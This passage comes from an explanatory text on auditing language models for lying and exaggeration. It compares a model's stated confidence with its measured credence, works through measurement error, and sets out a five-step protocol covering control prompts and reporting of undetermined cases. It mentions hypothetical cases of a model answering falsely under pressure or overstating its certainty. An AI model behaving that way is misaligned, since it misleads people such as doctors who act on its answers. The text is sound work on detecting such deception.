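So asserting it at 0.6 isn't a lie on either view. It isn't a lie under Ren and colleagues' definition either, because the statement agrees with the model's best guess. But the statement may badly mislead a doctor who takes a flat statement to mean near certainty and treats only when the probability is above 0.8. The same statement would be fine if she had asked for a best guess.

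The doctor can remove the ambiguity by telling the model to answer "Yes" only if it is at least 80% sure. If the model understands the instruction, a "Yes" then also asserts that it is at least 80% sure, which is false if its credence is 0.6. The model also makes a claim about its confidence if it writes "I am 95% sure". The auditor should then compare 0.95 with the credence of 0.6 and call the difference an exaggeration, even though the model does think that the patient is ill.

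Measurement error matters most when the measured credence is close to 0.5. Suppose the measured credence is 0.45 and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are normally distributed and all credences were equally likely beforehand, there is about a 31% chance that the real credence is above 0.5, so the auditor shouldn't call the model a liar on that evidence. At a measured credence of 0.2, the chance is about 0.1%.

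### A protocol for the auditor

1. Choose the channel before looking at the results. A neutral yes/no answer may be enough for a charge of plain lying, but a charge of exaggeration needs a measure of credence. If the model's reasoning from the same session is available, use it as additional evidence, and don't treat silence there as proof of honesty.

2. Check the channel on questions with known answers that the model reliably gets right. Include negated statements, and honest answers given under pressure as well as lies. Set the threshold on these cases, not on unrelated chat. To establish a false-alarm rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 300 honest answers without a single false alarm, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.

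3. Require stability across prompts. Reword the question, reverse it, and vary the details that make it look like a test. Then run a control that keeps the facts in the pressure prompt and removes the reason to lie. In the hospital example, that means mentioning the negative blood test without asking for reassurance. If the model still answers "No", the blood test probably changed its belief.

4. Test use. Give the model a task that depends on the belief without asking about it, as the French translation did. If the channel gives a probability, apply Yamin and colleagues' test of whether the model's choices reveal anything about the outcome that the probability leaves out.

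5. Report an "undetermined" class. It should contain unstable beliefs, credences too close to the line, evasive replies and apparent role-play. Suppose 660 of 1,000 answers match the measured belief, 40 contradict it and 300 are undetermined. Before any correction for errors in the first two groups, the lie rate is somewhere between 4% and 34%, and the auditor should report that range instead of an honesty score of 96%.
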